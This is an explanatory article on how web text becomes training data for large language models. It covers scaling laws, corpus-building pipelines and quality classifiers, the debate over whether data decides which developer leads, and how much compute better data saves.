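# The Value of High-Quality Web Data in the Race to Build Advanced AI

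## How web text becomes training data, and why it is said to decide the race

High-quality web data is text that AI developers collect from public web pages and clean to train language models. Frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time, learn mostly from this text, along with books, scientific papers and computer code. A few companies compete to build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek in China. They all start from much the same network design, the transformer, so some researchers conclude that the training text must explain why some models are better than others, and that whoever has the best text will lead.

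### Tokens, parameters and compute

A language model processes text as tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. A program called a tokenizer splits the text, and different tokenizers split it differently, so token totals from different developers are only roughly comparable. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a model of that name, gives the size of the model's training text as 12.5 trillion tokens. It says the same text would come to more than 15 trillion tokens with any of the other tokenizers it compares, because the model's own tokenizer can combine several words into one token.

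The model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, it processes a huge body of text, called the corpus, and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually follows more likely. Web pages can serve as training data because nobody has to label the text. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. A loss of 2 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among about seven equally likely tokens.

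After pretraining, developers post-train the model, using examples of good answers, human ratings and tasks that a program can grade to turn it into a useful assistant or agent. Which stage matters more is still an open question, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026). On one view, the model's knowledge comes mostly from pretraining, and post-training only gives it a good way to use that knowledge. The case for web text relies on something like this view.

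Researchers count the compute that training consumes in FLOP, single arithmetic operations, and estimate it as

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The 6 arises because each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training program traces the error back to correct the parameters. For a current example, take the larger model in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). It has 1.6 trillion parameters but switches on only 49 billion of them for any one token, and it trained on 33 trillion tokens. Six times 49 billion times 33 trillion is about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The formula also contains the trade-off that every developer faces: on a fixed budget, a bigger model gets less text.

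### What more text buys

Scaling laws are formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) found that loss falls as a power law in both model size and data. Each doubling multiplies the loss by the same factor, which was about 0.95 for parameters and, as their exponent implies, about 0.94 for data. The gains are therefore predictable, but each further improvement of a few per cent requires twice as large an increase as the last. For ten times the compute, they advised making the model 5.5 times larger and the training text only 1.8 times larger. Developers followed this advice, and for two years they trained most large models on around 300 billion tokens.

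A DeepMind paper, now usually known by the name of its model, Chinchilla, overturned that advice. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted their losses to

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E, about 1.69, is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, because language is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by the limited amount of text. The fit gave A ≈ 406, B ≈ 411, α ≈ 0.34 and β ≈ 0.28.

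The team then used the compute budget of an older DeepMind model, Gopher (280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens), to train Chinchilla (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens). The formula gives Gopher a penalty of 0.05 for its limited size and 0.25 for its limited text, which means it had too little data for its size. Chinchilla's penalties are 0.08 and 0.16, which lowers the predicted loss from 1.99 to 1.94. Although the drop is small, Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks, including by more than seven points on MMLU, an exam-style test.

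At the best split of a compute budget, one per cent more parameters (N) must lower the loss by as much as one per cent more text (D), which gives αA/N^α = βB/D^β. If the two exponents are equal, D/N is (B/A)^(1/α) at every budget, so parameters and text should grow in proportion. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) gives this derivation and notes that α ≈ 0.35 with B ≈ 2.85A yields the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter. Ten times the compute then calls for about 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the earlier, different answer partly on a fixed training schedule, which made runs on little text look worse than necessary. Others have since confirmed the proportional growth. The exact ratio is less certain, as *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, cites work in which better text lowered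 the best number of tokens per parameter.

Developers now train models on more text than Chinchilla's ratio prescribes. The ratio minimises training compute alone, but a model with N parameters also uses about 2N FLOP for every token it reads or writes in use, so a smaller model saves money on every request. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) added this compute to the calculation in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*. In their example, a developer plans to train a 13-billion-parameter model and expects users to run two trillion tokens through it. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on enough extra text to match its quality cuts total compute by 17%. The researchers also trained 47 models to see whether small ones stop improving as they are trained on more text. The smallest still improved at 10,000 tokens per parameter and the larger ones at up to 1,000, though more slowly than a formula fitted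 to ordinary training runs predicts.

The table gives van Duijn and colleagues' figures for the older models and *DeepSeek-V4*'s for the newest, with compute worked out as 6ND.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ |
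| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 286 | 8.4 × 10²² |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion active | 33 trillion | 673 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on about 21 tokens per parameter if all 1.6 trillion of its parameters are counted. The Chinchilla rule comes from models that use every parameter for every token, so it isn't obvious whether to apply it here to all the parameters or only to those used for each token. Either way, the demand for text has grown more than a hundredfold since GPT-3.

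### From web page to corpus

Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages. In 2024 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, documented the whole process of building FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, from that archive. More recent pipelines differ in order and tools but follow much the same steps.

An automated program called a crawler visits web pages and saves them. Common Crawl has done this since 2007 and releases a new crawl every month or two. The April 2024 crawl held 2.7 billion pages and 386 tebibytes of raw page code.

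**Text extraction.** Much of a saved page is formatting code, menus and advertisements. Common Crawl supplies a ready-made text version, but Hugging Face judged it poor for training and extracted the text again from the raw pages, even though this is one of the most expensive steps. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which describes a Turkish model, also rejects Common Crawl's version because menus and boilerplate remain in it. Fresh extraction does not remove all the clutter. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) reports finding advertisements and navigation bars even in its filtered text, and training a separate model to remove them line by line.

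**Language detection** uses a small classifier to guess the language of each document. JoyAI's pipeline keeps only documents confidently classified as English or Chinese, and the Turkish pipeline keeps only Turkish ones, so each corpus covers only part of the web.

**Rule-based cleaning.** Simple rules then remove known malicious sites, pages with repeated text and pages with hardly any prose. One of Hugging Face's rules removes pages where fewer than about 12% of lines end in punctuation, which tend to be short lists or leftover layout text such as "Home" and "Sign up". To choose its rules, the company trained pairs of small models, identical except that one learned from text with a rule applied and the other from text without that rule applied, and compared their test scores. It kept three of seventeen candidate rules. However, van Duijn and colleagues warn that automated filters sometimes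 discard legitimate writing in dialects such as African American English.

Developers remove duplicate documents because the same text turns up on mirror sites, on aggregators and in repeated crawls. Comparing every pair of documents would take far too long, so they use a shortcut called MinHash. It computes 112 short fingerprints for each document, in 14 groups of eight, and treats two documents as duplicates if all eight fingerprints in any one group match. For two documents with similarity s, the chance of a match is 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴, which is 56% at a similarity of 0.7 and 98.8% at 0.85.

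Hugging Face found that removing more duplicates does not always improve training data, contrary to what it had assumed. When it removed duplicates across all its crawls at once, only 4 trillion tokens remained, and the resulting models barely improved. In one crawl from 2013, the 10% of the text it kept was worse for training than the 90% it removed. The company guesses that text with no copy anywhere else is often junk. It went back to removing duplicates within each crawl separately, which left 20 trillion tokens and produced better models.

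**Quality scoring.** Developers use a quality classifier, a small model, to score documents and keep only those that score highly. Hugging Face used one that scores educational value to remove 92% of its FineWeb dataset. More recently, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports filtering out bad machine translation and text written by less capable models, both of which have become more common online since the first web training corpora appeared.

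Finally, developers mix the web text with books, code and other sources in proportions they choose. Meta's Llama 3 models used roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text, according to *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026). The 20.7 trillion training tokens for JoyAI's model come from web crawls, code repositories, PDF documents and synthetic data, which is text a model writes for use in training. The order can also matter, and many developers start with general web text and add more mathematics and code later.

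FineWeb's token counts show how much text is discarded. Basic filtering left 36 trillion tokens, removing duplicates left 20 trillion, the extra rules left 15 trillion, and the educational subset has 1.3 trillion, about one twenty-eighth of the first count. How much "good text" exists depends heavily on how strictly a developer filters. Almost none of this is secret, since the archive is free and Hugging Face has published both its method and the finished corpus.

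### The argument that data decides

The claim that web data will settle who builds the most advanced AI is really a chain of claims:

1. What a model can do follows the quality and quantity of its training data.
2. Good public text is finite.
3. The substitutes for it are imperfect.
4. Developers can measure what a body of text is worth, and so put a price on it.
5. Its holders can withhold it.
6. So those who hold it will lead.

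No single author sets it out in quite this form, but a few essays supply most of the parts.

*The “it” in AI models is the dataset* (Betker, 2023) is the bluntest statement of the link between data and capability. James Betker had spent almost a year training generative models at OpenAI, and kept noticing that models of quite different design produced similar results when they learned from the same data, given enough parameters and training. Betker concluded that a model's behaviour is "determined by your dataset, nothing else". This is a practitioner's impression, without published measurements, and a developer short of compute never reaches the point where designs converge. The scaling laws likewise include the size of the model as well as the amount of text, and the quality of the text enters only through the fitted constants.

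In July 2025, Kevin Lu argued from history that modern AI owes its progress to the internet rather than the transformer. Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets* makes a similar argument, tying each milestone in the field to the first large-scale use of a new data source: the labelled photographs of ImageNet, then web text, then human ratings, then "verifiers" such as calculators and compilers that can check a model's answers. The pattern is real, but each source also needed a method that could learn from it, so it is hard to tell from the history whether data or methods were scarcer.

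The fullest version of this argument is Will DePue's *A Stargate for Data* (July 2026). DePue calls the internet a "one-time civilizational subsidy to deep learning" because people spent decades putting writing online for other reasons, and AI developers could then use it for free. DePue argues that the web does not produce good new text nearly fast enough to keep up with scaling. More data-efficient methods may come, but nobody can predict when, and no method can recover knowledge that was never written down. As evidence, DePue observes that today's systems are almost always weakest where web coverage is thin. This pattern is suggestive, but the strongest fields, code and mathematics, are also the ones where a program can grade the answers, which may explain part of their strength.

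DePue expects the value of one more dataset to rise as models improve, since a gain of one per cent is worth a great deal if it separates a system that does 99% of a job from one that does all of it. DePue also views compute as a commodity and predicts that data will be "a major moat", a lasting advantage that rivals cannot easily copy.

DePue thinks frontier models have resembled one another so closely because they trained on substantially the same internet. That fits Betker's observation about convergence, and it is evidence against the idea that public web text gives any laboratory a lead, since they all have it. The advantage DePue has in mind comes from private records that laboratories license, books they scan, and tasks they pay experts to write. In July 2026, DePue attributed OpenAI's strength in mathematics and Anthropic's in cybersecurity to focused collection of this kind. The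 argument therefore starts with web text but ends with private and commissioned data, and support for the value of one doesn't automatically carry over to the other.

The word "hold" is also ambiguous, because the companies that own the data may not be the ones building the models. A reader who replied to DePue's essay argued that as private data grows more valuable, its owners gain bargaining power, and that most of them would be foolish to let an AI laboratory train on it at all. If so, these owners may have little interest in helping the laboratories lead.

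## What makes text high quality

The argument that data decides the race starts from the claim that better text makes a better model. Developers consider text better if training on it gives an otherwise identical model higher test scores. Hugging Face used this definition when it chose FineWeb's cleaning rules.

To write this down, let S(X; N, C, T) be the average score, on a set of tests T, of a model with N parameters trained with compute C on text from corpus X. Corpus X is of higher quality than corpus Y, for that N, C and T, if

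S(X; N, C, T) > S(Y; N, C, T)

Text quality depends on the developer's model, budget and tests. A change in any of these may change which of two pages ranks higher, so the same page can help one developer and be useless to another.

Some evidence suggests that the ranking of text datasets can change with scale. In *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) made 23 versions of Common Crawl text with different filters and rewrites. They trained over 2,000 models of 100 million to 8 billion parameters on these versions and fitted a scaling law to each version. The fitted curves often cross, so the version with the lowest loss at a small scale can fall behind at a larger one. The best version also depends on whether compute, model size or text is the scarce resource. When the team ranked filters by the constants in these fits, the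 rankings for different kinds of test text, such as court opinions and film subtitles, agreed only moderately (correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5). The exact crossing points deserve little trust, though. Several of the fits put the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text at 0.5 or less, compared with 1.69 in the Chinchilla scaling law, which suggests that they extrapolate badly.

The definition does not require text to be true, well written or free of legal problems. The classifiers described below score a page on its text alone. None of them checks facts or licences, so a clearly written false page or a pirated textbook can pass. Style does affect the scores, however.

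### From Reddit votes to classifiers

OpenAI used human votes to choose GPT-2's training text. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) reports serious quality problems in Common Crawl. Earlier researchers had dealt with them by keeping only the documents most similar to the test they cared about. Radford and colleagues did not want to assume what tasks the model would face, so they collected pages linked on Reddit that had received at least three karma, roughly upvotes minus downvotes. After cleaning, the 45 million links yielded about 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text, which the team named WebText. Three karma is a weak signal of quality because, by the researchers' own description, it may only mean that other users found a link funny.

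For GPT-3, OpenAI went back to Common Crawl and trained a classifier to find the better pages in it. The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), describes the method. The positive examples came from WebText, Wikipedia and a collection of web books, and the negative examples from unfiltered Common Crawl. The classifier gave each page a score s between 0 and 1, and OpenAI kept the page if a random number drawn from a Pareto distribution exceeded 1 − s. With the setting OpenAI used, the chance of keeping a page works out as

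P(keep) = (2 − s)⁻⁹

A page with a score of 1 always stays, one with 0.9 stays 42% of the time, one with 0.5 stays 2.6% of the time, and one with 0 stays about 0.2% of the time. OpenAI let some low-scoring pages through so that the corpus would include text unlike its examples.

*The Pile* (2021), an 800-gigabyte open collection, applied the same rule less strictly, with an exponent of 3. This kept 24% of its web text, while an exponent of 9 would have kept 6%. It used 3 because that value left the amount of text the project needed. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) then compared models trained on equal 40-gigabyte samples, filtered with exponents from 1 to 8. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) summarizes that work as showing that aggressive filtering can lower performance on a wide range of tasks, because resemblance to the chosen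 examples is a poor measure of usefulness.

### FineWeb-Edu: scoring pages as teaching material

By 2024 language models had become good enough to do the judging themselves. Hugging Face built FineWeb-Edu, the educational subset of FineWeb, in four steps:

1. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a model from Meta, scored 500,000 FineWeb pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, adding points for each criterion that a page met.
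2. Hugging Face trained a much smaller model to reproduce those scores, because running the large one on 15 trillion tokens would have cost too much. The small model uses a ready-made network to turn a page into a list of numbers that represents its content, and only a final layer learns to turn that list into a score.
3. The small model scored all of FineWeb, which took 6,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips.
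4. Hugging Face discarded every page that scored below 3.

The positive examples in this method are the pages that Llama rated 3 or higher, with none picked by hand. The small model reproduces Llama's classification fairly well, with an F1 score (which counts both wrongly kept and wrongly discarded pages) of 82%.

*The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiments behind FineWeb. The team trained models with 1.71 billion parameters, using 28 billion tokens to test a filter or 350 billion to confirm the main results. For each version of the data, it trained two models with different random samples and starting values, then averaged their scores on eight tests. It chose tests on which small models score above chance and get similar results from run to run.

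Models trained on FineWeb-Edu did much better than those trained on plain FineWeb on MMLU and on ARC, a set of school science questions. Stricter thresholds, which kept only pages that scored above 3, raised the knowledge and reasoning scores further but clearly lowered scores on HellaSwag and PIQA, two tests of everyday common sense. Even the threshold of 3 slightly lowered HellaSwag scores in the long run. The best threshold therefore depends on which of these tests a developer cares about. Hugging Face also released a version with a threshold of 2, which has 5.4 trillion tokens instead of 1.3 trillion, for developers who need more text.

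The FineWeb-Edu classifier's scores for educational value depend partly on style. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia, telling it to change the presentation but not the information. This raised the average FineWeb-Edu score from 1.19 to 1.49, and raised scores from two similar Nvidia classifiers by more. Between 5% and 7% of the pages, depending on the classifier, went from rejected to accepted. Students who rated 100 pages by the same criteria scored them 0.77 points lower on average than Llama did, although the researchers had picked pages on which the rewriting had made the most difference.

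Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz treat the changed decisions as errors, but that isn't certain by the definition above, because they didn't train any models on the rewritten pages, and rewritten text can be useful training data. The experiment does show that the score doesn't measure the information on a page, since the score changed while the information stayed roughly the same.

### DCLM: the same recipe for every corpus

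Comparing corpora across published models is hard because the models also differ in design and compute. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), usually called DCLM, introduced a testbed in which researchers can change only the data. It provides 240 trillion tokens extracted from Common Crawl and a fixed training recipe at five scales, from a model of 412 million parameters trained on 8.2 billion tokens to one of 6.9 billion parameters trained on 276 billion. The main score, CORE, averages 22 tests, each rescaled so that guessing gives 0 and perfect answers give 100.

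The team compared several ways of choosing pages by training 1.4-billion-parameter models on the selected text. Models trained on text that had only gone through rule-based cleaning scored 27.5. Choosing pages by PageRank, a measure of how many links lead to them, lowered the score to 26.1. Asking a language model whether each page would be useful gave 28.6. The highest score, 30.2, came from choosing pages with fastText, a simple classifier that looks at single words and pairs of neighbouring words.

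To build the classifier, the team collected about 400,000 documents, half of them positive examples and half negative. The positive examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers largely written by AI models, and from the highest-scoring posts on Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The negative examples were a random sample of RefinedWeb, a web corpus cleaned by rules alone. The team trained the classifier to tell the two groups apart, used it to score every page in the pool, and kept the top 10%.

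The choice of positive examples mattered a great deal. The table shows results for models with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 138 billion tokens.

| Positive examples | Share of pages kept | CORE | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes and Explain Like I'm Five | 10% | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| Mix resembling GPT-3's | 10% | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| OpenWebText2 (an open imitation of WebText) | 10% | 34.7 | 25.0 |
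| OpenHermes and Explain Like I'm Five | 15% | 39.8 | 27.2 |
| OpenHermes and Explain Like I'm Five | 20% | 38.7 | 24.2 |

The original RefinedWeb scored 36.9 on CORE at this size. Filtering with a classifier trained on Wikipedia apparently brought no improvement over that score, though the comparison isn't exact because the team filtered its own reconstruction of RefinedWeb. MMLU is not very informative here, since guessing gives 25%. The team also found that human judgments of quality were of limited use in picking good training text.

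The finished corpus, DCLM-Baseline, has 3.8 trillion tokens, about 1.6% of the pool. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 280 billion tokens from it scored 48.9 on CORE and 50.8% on MMLU, compared with 41.9 and 37.3% for the same size of model trained on the same number of tokens from FineWeb-Edu. A longer run on 2.6 trillion tokens reached 63.7% on MMLU, close to the 66.2% of Llama 3 8B, which was trained on 15 trillion. The longer run also included code and mathematics collections, so the web filter was not the only possible reason for its score.

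Ten corpora ranked in nearly the same order at DCLM's smaller scales as at 7 billion parameters, with correlations of 0.89 and 0.92. Ardalani and colleagues warn against relying on small experiments, but many of the crossings they report come from curves extended well beyond the fairly narrow range of scales over which DCLM measured test scores. Small trials probably predict the results of somewhat larger runs well, but not those of runs a thousand times larger, where filtering may even stop helping.

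### What newer pipelines add

Since then, developers have mostly changed how they pick positive examples and how much text they discard. *MiniCPM4* (2025), a report on small models for phones and laptops, proposes choosing positive examples that have been shown to improve a model in training, instead of relying on a language model's ratings or hand selection. It then trains a fastText classifier on them, as DCLM did.

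*FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline from the company BluBridge that is designed to discard less text. It cuts bad lines out of a page where possible instead of discarding the whole page, then keeps the page if either of two classifiers accepts it. One is DCLM's classifier, and the team trained the other on pages that resemble the practice questions of nine standard tests. From one crawl, FLUX keeps 50 billion tokens where DCLM keeps 40 billion. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on 60 billion tokens averaged 51.9% with FLUX and 50.5% with DCLM, though the difference on MMLU was only 0.16 points. The gain is less impressive than it looks because the team evaluated on the same nine tests that guided the second classifier.

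Google researchers have worked on the cost of judging instead. In *TBDFILTERING*, Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues (2026) group similar pages into clusters, and the clusters into larger clusters, to form a tree. Starting at the top, a language model rates a random sample from each cluster. If nearly all the sample is good, the algorithm keeps the whole cluster, and if nearly all of it is bad, it discards the cluster. Otherwise it splits the cluster and repeats the process on the parts. The researchers prove that if the algorithm ends with K clusters and samples n pages from each one it examines, it needs at most 2Kn ratings. With probability 1 − δ, the average quality of what it keeps or discards misses its target by no more than

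√(ln(1.3K/δ) / n)

With 1,000 clusters, 1,000 samples from each and 95% confidence, the method needs at most two million ratings and has an error of about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Models of 270 million to 4 billion parameters, trained on 172 billion tokens chosen this way, beat models trained on random samples across eight tests. They also beat models trained on data chosen by FineWeb-Edu's method, but the researchers call that comparison inconclusive because the two methods used different language models for the ratings. The researchers gave their rating model FineWeb-Edu's instructions, so their method applies the existing idea of quality with less computation.

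### The extraction tool changes what passes

A classifier scores whatever text an extraction tool recovers from a page, and different tools recover different text. In *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026), Li, Gardner and colleagues at Apple, Stanford and the University of Washington ran DCLM's filters on the output of three popular tools: Resiliparse (used by DCLM), Trafilatura (used by FineWeb) and jusText. Of the pages that passed with at least one tool, 61% passed with only one. Yet models trained on the three resulting corpora scored about the same on standard tests, which is probably why earlier developers had treated the choice of tool as unimportant.

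Pooling the pages from all three tools, with a slightly looser threshold for two of them, gave 71% more tokens with no loss on the main set of standard tests. Another round of deduplication, run on the versions with the original thresholds, removed 7–8% of the tokens. Loosening the filter on a single tool's output to get a similar amount of text cut the MMLU score from 52.9% to 47.4%, while the pooled corpus scored 50.8%. Many pages that a pipeline rejects as poor are therefore good pages that the software has damaged.

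### Hard cases

Whether text counts as high quality depends on the tests used to judge it. By standard tests alone, web pages with data tables would count as low quality, but they help models answer questions about tables. DCLM's 7-billion-parameter model and Llama 3 8B score nearly the same on standard tests, but on WikiTableQuestions, a test of this skill, Li, Gardner and colleagues measured 5.0 for the DCLM model and 29.3 for Llama. They then trained a new model on a mix in which a fifth of the text came from pages with data tables. It scored 11.9, while one trained on twice as much text but none of these pages scored 1.1. When they extracted the text with jusText, which usually deletes tables, the score was only 1.6. Adding table pages in the last stage of training the DCLM model raised its table score from 5.0 to 22.7 but lowered its average on standard tests from 56.0 to 53.7. Blending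 the parameters of the old and new models recovered most of that loss.

A forum quarrel may contain a rare fix for a software fault. Older rule-based filters, such as the one for Google's C4 corpus, discard any page that contains a word from a list of bad words, so one insult is enough to lose the fix. FLUX removes only the offending lines. A quality classifier may still reject the page, and FineWeb-Edu's classifier can process only 512 tokens at a time, so a fix near the end of a long thread may not affect its score unless the developer splits the page.

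Nobody seems to have tested quarrels specifically, but Li, Gardner and colleagues tested web pages that mix code with ordinary writing, including forum pages. When they added these pages, along with ordinary source code, late in a model's training, its average score for writing code rose from 22.5 to 25.0. When they added them from the start of a new model's training, the score fell from 18.9 to 18.1. The differences are small, and the team couldn't afford repeat runs to check them. If they are real, a page's value also depends on what the model has already learned, which the definition above accounts for only if the rest of the training text is fixed too.

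Language filters usually discard text in a small language before anyone measures its quality. For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues keep a page only if a classifier is at least 65% confident that it is in English, which excludes even an excellent Welsh encyclopedia article. This rule makes sense if all the tests are in English but is plainly wrong for a Welsh assistant. Good quality filters are also harder to find for other languages. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) reports that large-scale studies of classifier-based filtering remain limited even for Arabic, a widely spoken language.

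A diverse academic collection can look bad for a similar reason. The DCLM team tried replacing a third of its filtered web text with Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, code and answers from expert forums. The same additions had improved weaker web corpora by 1.4 to 2.2 points on CORE, but they lowered the score of DCLM's own text from 31.1 to 29.5. CORE mostly measures general language understanding, so the drop doesn't show that scientific papers are poor training data. The team says its models are weaker at code and mathematics because it concentrated on language. The result does mean that a prestigious source isn't automatically better than well-filtered web pages, which matters to anyone who plans to pay for one.

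### Do classifiers only find text that resembles the tests?

These cases all support the objection that the classifiers may select text that looks like exam questions, and that the apparent quality may be an illusion. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) examined how this kind of filter works in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (originally titled *The Data-Quality Illusion*). They trained 350-million-parameter models on smaller and smaller top-scoring slices of a web corpus, using five different sets of good examples. For four of the five sets, stricter filtering steadily improved accuracy on ARC-Easy, the easier half of the ARC science questions.

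The models mostly did not become better at predicting the good examples, though they should have if the filter worked by finding text like those examples. As the filter became stricter, loss on the good examples fell at first and then rose, in some cases ending up higher than for a model trained on unfiltered text. The exception was the filter that used ARC-Easy's own questions as the good examples. That filter also gave the highest ARC-Easy accuracy, as the objection predicts.

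The reason lies in what a classifier computes. An ideal one gives a page x the score

s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x))

where p_good is how likely the page is to appear among the good examples and p_web how likely it is to appear on the ordinary web. Suppose page A has a probability of 0.010 in both, which gives it a score of 0.5. Page B has 0.002 among the good examples and 0.0002 on the web, and its score is 0.91. Page B wins although it is five times less typical of the good examples, because it is very unlike the ordinary web. So the filter works largely by removing typical web text. It also gives little weight to those good examples that resemble ordinary web pages, and these turned out to be the ones least like the tests.

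Filtered text can be better for training than the "good" text used to build the filter. Nait Saada and colleagues used a classifier to select the best fifth of the web corpus as a new good set, large enough to train on. They then used that set to train a second classifier and kept its top 1%. A model trained on that 1% reached 53.8% accuracy, against 50.1% for one trained directly on the good set.

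They also propose a stricter definition of quality, called data-conditioning, under which clean text is better than dirty text if a model trained on the clean text predicts the dirty text at least as well as a model trained on the dirty text does. When the team created dirty text by shuffling the tokens of some documents, the cleaner versions mostly met this standard. Slices chosen by a quality classifier did not meet it. The researchers conclude that such classifiers should be seen only as a way to align training text with the tests used to evaluate models.

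The DCLM results answer part of the objection. The gains do not come from leaked questions. When Li, Fang and colleagues removed every passage that seemed to match an MMLU question and trained again, the score rose from 51.8% to 52.7%. The gains also do not depend on one exam. DCLM's positive examples beat the GPT-3 mix by 3.5 points on the 22 CORE tests and by 1.4 points on the full set of 53. The smaller gain on the wider set may mean that part of the benefit is specific to certain tests, although some of the extra tests may be too hard for models of this size to show a difference. Much of what the filters remove, such as spam and garbled text, is bad for almost any purpose. Nait Saada and colleagues agree that removing bad text at scale is the main value of filtering, and they advise against training on a tiny "golden" subset.

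The rest of the objection is correct. A high classifier score doesn't show that a page is good in itself, and a model trained on the corpus that gives the best results on one set of tests can still be nearly unable to read a table. The relational definition still holds, since the tests are part of it, but it is only as useful as those tests. The tests in the filtering experiments are mostly short questions put to models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, so they are weak evidence about which text would most help a frontier model with a day of software work.

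## How much computing power better data saves

A better corpus raises a model's test scores, and so does more compute. Researchers can therefore state the value of a corpus as the extra compute needed to produce the same gain. Developers have to divide their money between data, model design and chips, and this measure lets them compare the benefits of all three in the same unit.

### The compute multiplier

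A compute multiplier is the number of times less compute a model needs to reach the same score after an improvement. To measure one, researchers train models on several budgets, with and without the improvement, and draw a curve of score against compute for each version. If the old version reaches a certain score with compute C and the new one reaches it with C′, the multiplier is

m = C / C′

In an invented example, models trained on corpus A score 20 + 10x and models trained on corpus B score 28 + 8x, where x is the number of tenfold increases in compute above 10¹⁷ FLOP. To score 40, a model needs x = 2 on corpus A, which is 10¹⁹ FLOP, but only x = 1.5 on corpus B, which is about 3.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The multiplier is about 3.2, so switching to B saves more than two thirds of the compute.

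The multiplier in this example depends on the score. It is 5.6 for a score of 30 but 1 for a score of 60, because the two curves meet at 10²¹ FLOP. Above that, A is the better corpus. A multiplier measured with little compute applies to larger amounts only if the curves stay parallel, and most of the disagreements below are about whether they do.

In a 2025 passage quoted in the essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that every frontier company regularly finds new multipliers of this kind, often about 1.2, sometimes about 2 and once in a while about 10. With a multiplier of 2, a result that used to cost $10 million costs $5 million.

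The calculation usually leaves out the resources used to make the better corpus, such as the computing time Hugging Face spent scoring pages for FineWeb-Edu. A developer does this work once and can use the resulting corpus in many training runs.

### Old and new recipes on old and new text

In September 2026 two researchers separated the effects of better text and better model recipes by training models on every combination of old and new recipes and texts. They picked one published recipe and one public corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025. A recipe covers the network's details, the method for adjusting its parameters, and settings such as how fast it learns. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, a fully open model. The corpora range from OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's WebText with about 9 billion tokens, to UltraFineWeb, whose makers trained a classifier to predict which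 pages would improve a model.

The researchers used five compute budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP. At each budget, they tried several model sizes for every pairing and kept the size with the lowest loss on unseen text from the same corpus. All models used GPT-2's tokenizer. Some text is easier to predict than other text, so loss can't be used to rank the corpora here. The researchers instead compared the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests.

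At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data gave a compute multiplier of 12.0, and six years of better recipes gave 3.7. The researchers describe this as 3.24 times more gain from data. Because multipliers compound, it is fairer to compare how many times each improvement halved the compute needed. Data halved it 3.6 times and recipes 1.9 times, so data accounts for about two thirds of the combined progress.

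The researchers also found that the two kinds of gain were mostly independent. They trained all 49 pairings at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and fitted the scores to a simple sum:

score = average + effect of the recipe + effect of the corpus

This explained 88% of the variance in the scores. The other 12% includes both noise, since they trained each pairing only once, and any cases where a recipe worked especially well with a particular corpus. So a developer could apparently adopt a new corpus without changing the recipe and still get most of the benefit.

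However, multiplying the separate compute savings does not give the combined saving. The newest recipe on the newest corpus improved on the 2019 pairing by 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 times gives 44. The additive fit describes scores at a single compute budget, so it doesn't guarantee that compute savings combine in the same way. Forecasts often multiply separately measured gains, which probably overestimates the total.

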